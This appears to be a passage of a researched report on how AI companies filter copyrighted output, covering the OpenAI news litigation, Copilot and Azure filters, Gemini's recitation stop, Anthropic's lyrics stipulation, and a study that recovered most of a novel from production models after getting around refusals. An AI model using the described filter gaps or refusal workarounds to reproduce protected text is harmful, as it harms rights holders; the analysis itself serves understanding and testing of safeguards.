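OpenAI has better evidence than either side has made public. The documents Monaco reviewed for his testimony included "some metrics related to filter hits". Counting the hits and checking how many were real copies would show how much copied text the filter had stopped. It would also show how often the filter interrupted answers that had copied nothing, which nobody outside the company can measure.

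Whether to measure copying with or without a filter depends on the legal question. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports OpenAI on fair use, argues that a court should look at outputs "under realistic conditions" when it decides whether training was transformative (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). On that view, the relevant copies are those that reached ordinary users, and a filter is a legitimate part of the conditions. A court that asked whether the model itself contains a copy, as the Munich court did, would consider what the model can produce without a filter.

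### The fight over the sample

The publishers don't accept the 20 million conversations as a fair sample. Their July 2026 motion for sanctions asks the court to bar the sample and seeks payment of their legal costs. According to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, the publishers' central allegation is that OpenAI has hidden evidence.

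In their first objection, the News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The New York Times sued, including some after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve everything. The lost conversations included more than a million chosen for the sample, which OpenAI replaced with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements make up 10% of the sample.

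Replacing a tenth of the sample can't by itself turn a very low rate into a high one. If the lost conversations had contained copies of news articles at ten times the rate of the others, OpenAI's expert would have found about 46 copies instead of 24, or roughly one in 440,000 conversations. The larger deletions are more of a problem because they include chats that users erased or had set not to be saved. People who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles may have been more inclined to erase their chats, though this is speculation that nobody can now check.

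The second objection is that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. The sets of 78 million and 10 million contain none, so the disputed sample is the main evidence about articles that ChatGPT retrieved. A filter loaded with training data would also offer the least protection for these articles. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse browsing with pretraining, and that their motion concerns only pretraining.

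OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, and Wang called that version "unusable". A second version, in January 2026, had fewer redactions but still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains. Redaction interferes with a search for copies in the same way that a changed word interferes with a filter. If a politician's name is redacted from the middle of a copied 40-word sentence, a search finds two runs of fewer than 20 words. News is full of names, so the true lengths may be greater than 29 and 43 words. Whether this affected the counts depends on which version each expert searched and how the search treated the redactions, and the public briefs don't include either detail.

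The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In a sworn statement in May 2025, Monaco said that the company had no mechanism for finding specific content in a large set of logs and would have to design one. The publishers reply that Project Giraffe already had such tools. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different but closely related question. That distinction may be valid, because a Bloom filter can check conversations for the sequences that OpenAI loaded into it but can't find every article by a given publisher. It is harder to explain why the company argued for months about the cost of removing personal details from 20 million conversations when it already had 78 million with the details removed.

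In its mid-August reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company described the disputed conduct as routine in a heavily litigated case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* defends the company's resistance as a matter of users' privacy and says the newspaper originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations.

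That page's timeline of the case runs to 30 October 2026 and lists no ruling on the sanctions motion, though the timeline is selective. Stein also hadn't ruled on fair use by 11 November, when Hendrix reported that Stein had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. If Stein or Wang bars the sample, OpenAI will lose its main evidence that copying is rare.

### GitHub Copilot and Microsoft

GitHub has been more open about the rule behind Copilot's filter, which checks about 150 characters of code at a time. When GitHub introduced the setting in 2022, it could only hide matching suggestions. The company later added an option to show the match and its source.

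That choice suits code, where a match is often lawful to use if the programmer follows the licence. GitHub also doesn't have to decide which code is protected. The index covers only public GitHub repositories, so code from private repositories or other websites can pass the filter. The filter also tests for similar text, not similar programs.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells a related service called protected material detection to companies that build their own assistants. The documentation for Azure AI Content Safety describes one version for text and another for code. The text version looks for known lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web pages. According to the documentation in 2025, the service needed at least 110 characters of output, or about 18 words, so the opening of *The Green Ledger*, at 92 characters, would have been too short to submit on its own. The code version's index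 of GitHub repositories stopped at April 2023, so it couldn't recognise anything newer.

Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI products write, but companies that build on its Azure OpenAI service must use the text filter, among other measures, to qualify. Microsoft doesn't publish the filter's list of works or any error rates. A customer can find out whether the filter flags a particular answer, but not what share of lyrics or news articles it covers.

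### Google's recitation stop

Google's Gemini models sometimes stop partway through an answer, and developers see "RECITATION" given as the reason. According to Google's developer documentation, this happens when the company's software flags the output as reciting existing text. Gemini can also return citation data with an answer. This data marks where a cited passage begins and ends, and may include the source's web address and licence.

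The two features suggest that Google's software can look up the source of a match, at least for part of its collection, because a Bloom filter tests only whether an n-gram is in a set and can't supply a web address. Google doesn't publish the match length or explain what determines whether the software cites a passage or stops. Developers can adjust safety settings for categories such as harassment, but not for recitation, so a developer whose program handles statutes or old poems can't use the settings to exempt those texts.

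### Anthropic's agreement with music publishers

Concord, Universal Music and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over lyrics that Claude had reproduced, and asked for an order to prevent Claude from doing so again. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved a stipulation between the two sides that covered Anthropic's safeguards and settled that part of the dispute. The rest of the case continued.

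Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and to apply guardrails consistently to new models and products. It may change how they work as long as the changes don't materially reduce their effectiveness. If the music publishers find that Claude still produces lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly and tell them in writing how it will respond.

The agreement doesn't specify a match length, an acceptable error rate or a kind of filter, so Anthropic is free to replace a Bloom filter, if it has one, with something better. But "materially" is hard to apply because the public document doesn't include a measurement of how well the guardrails worked at the start. In practice, the right to complain may be more useful to the publishers than the promise, because it lets them report lyrics that the guardrails have missed.

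### Whole books from four commercial models

The most direct public test of commercial safeguards is *Extracting books from production language models*, which Ahmed and colleagues released in January 2026. They tried to recover books from four models and measured how much of each book came back in long, nearly exact blocks. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to get around refusals first? |
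|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. The percentages are the most they recovered in particular runs and are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would receive.

The novel has about 77,000 words, so Claude produced some 74,000 of them. An exact-match filter that held the book and checked every answer would have prevented this, even with a match length of 50 words, because the near-verbatim copies contained long unchanged stretches. So for the first three models, either no such filter was running on the access that the researchers used, or it didn't include this very famous book. Google had already documented its recitation stop, which evidently didn't prevent Gemini from reproducing most of the novel.

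The results are therefore evidence about what companies had deployed in 2025, and they don't show that exact matching fails when a provider uses it. They don't cover the companies' consumer apps, which may have filters that the developer interfaces lack. Newer models have since replaced all four.

GPT-4.1 produced the opening part of the book and then refused to continue. Either OpenAI's Bloom filter or training the model to refuse could have caused this, and the two can look the same from the outside. If the filter stopped the model, it let through about 3,000 words of the novel first.
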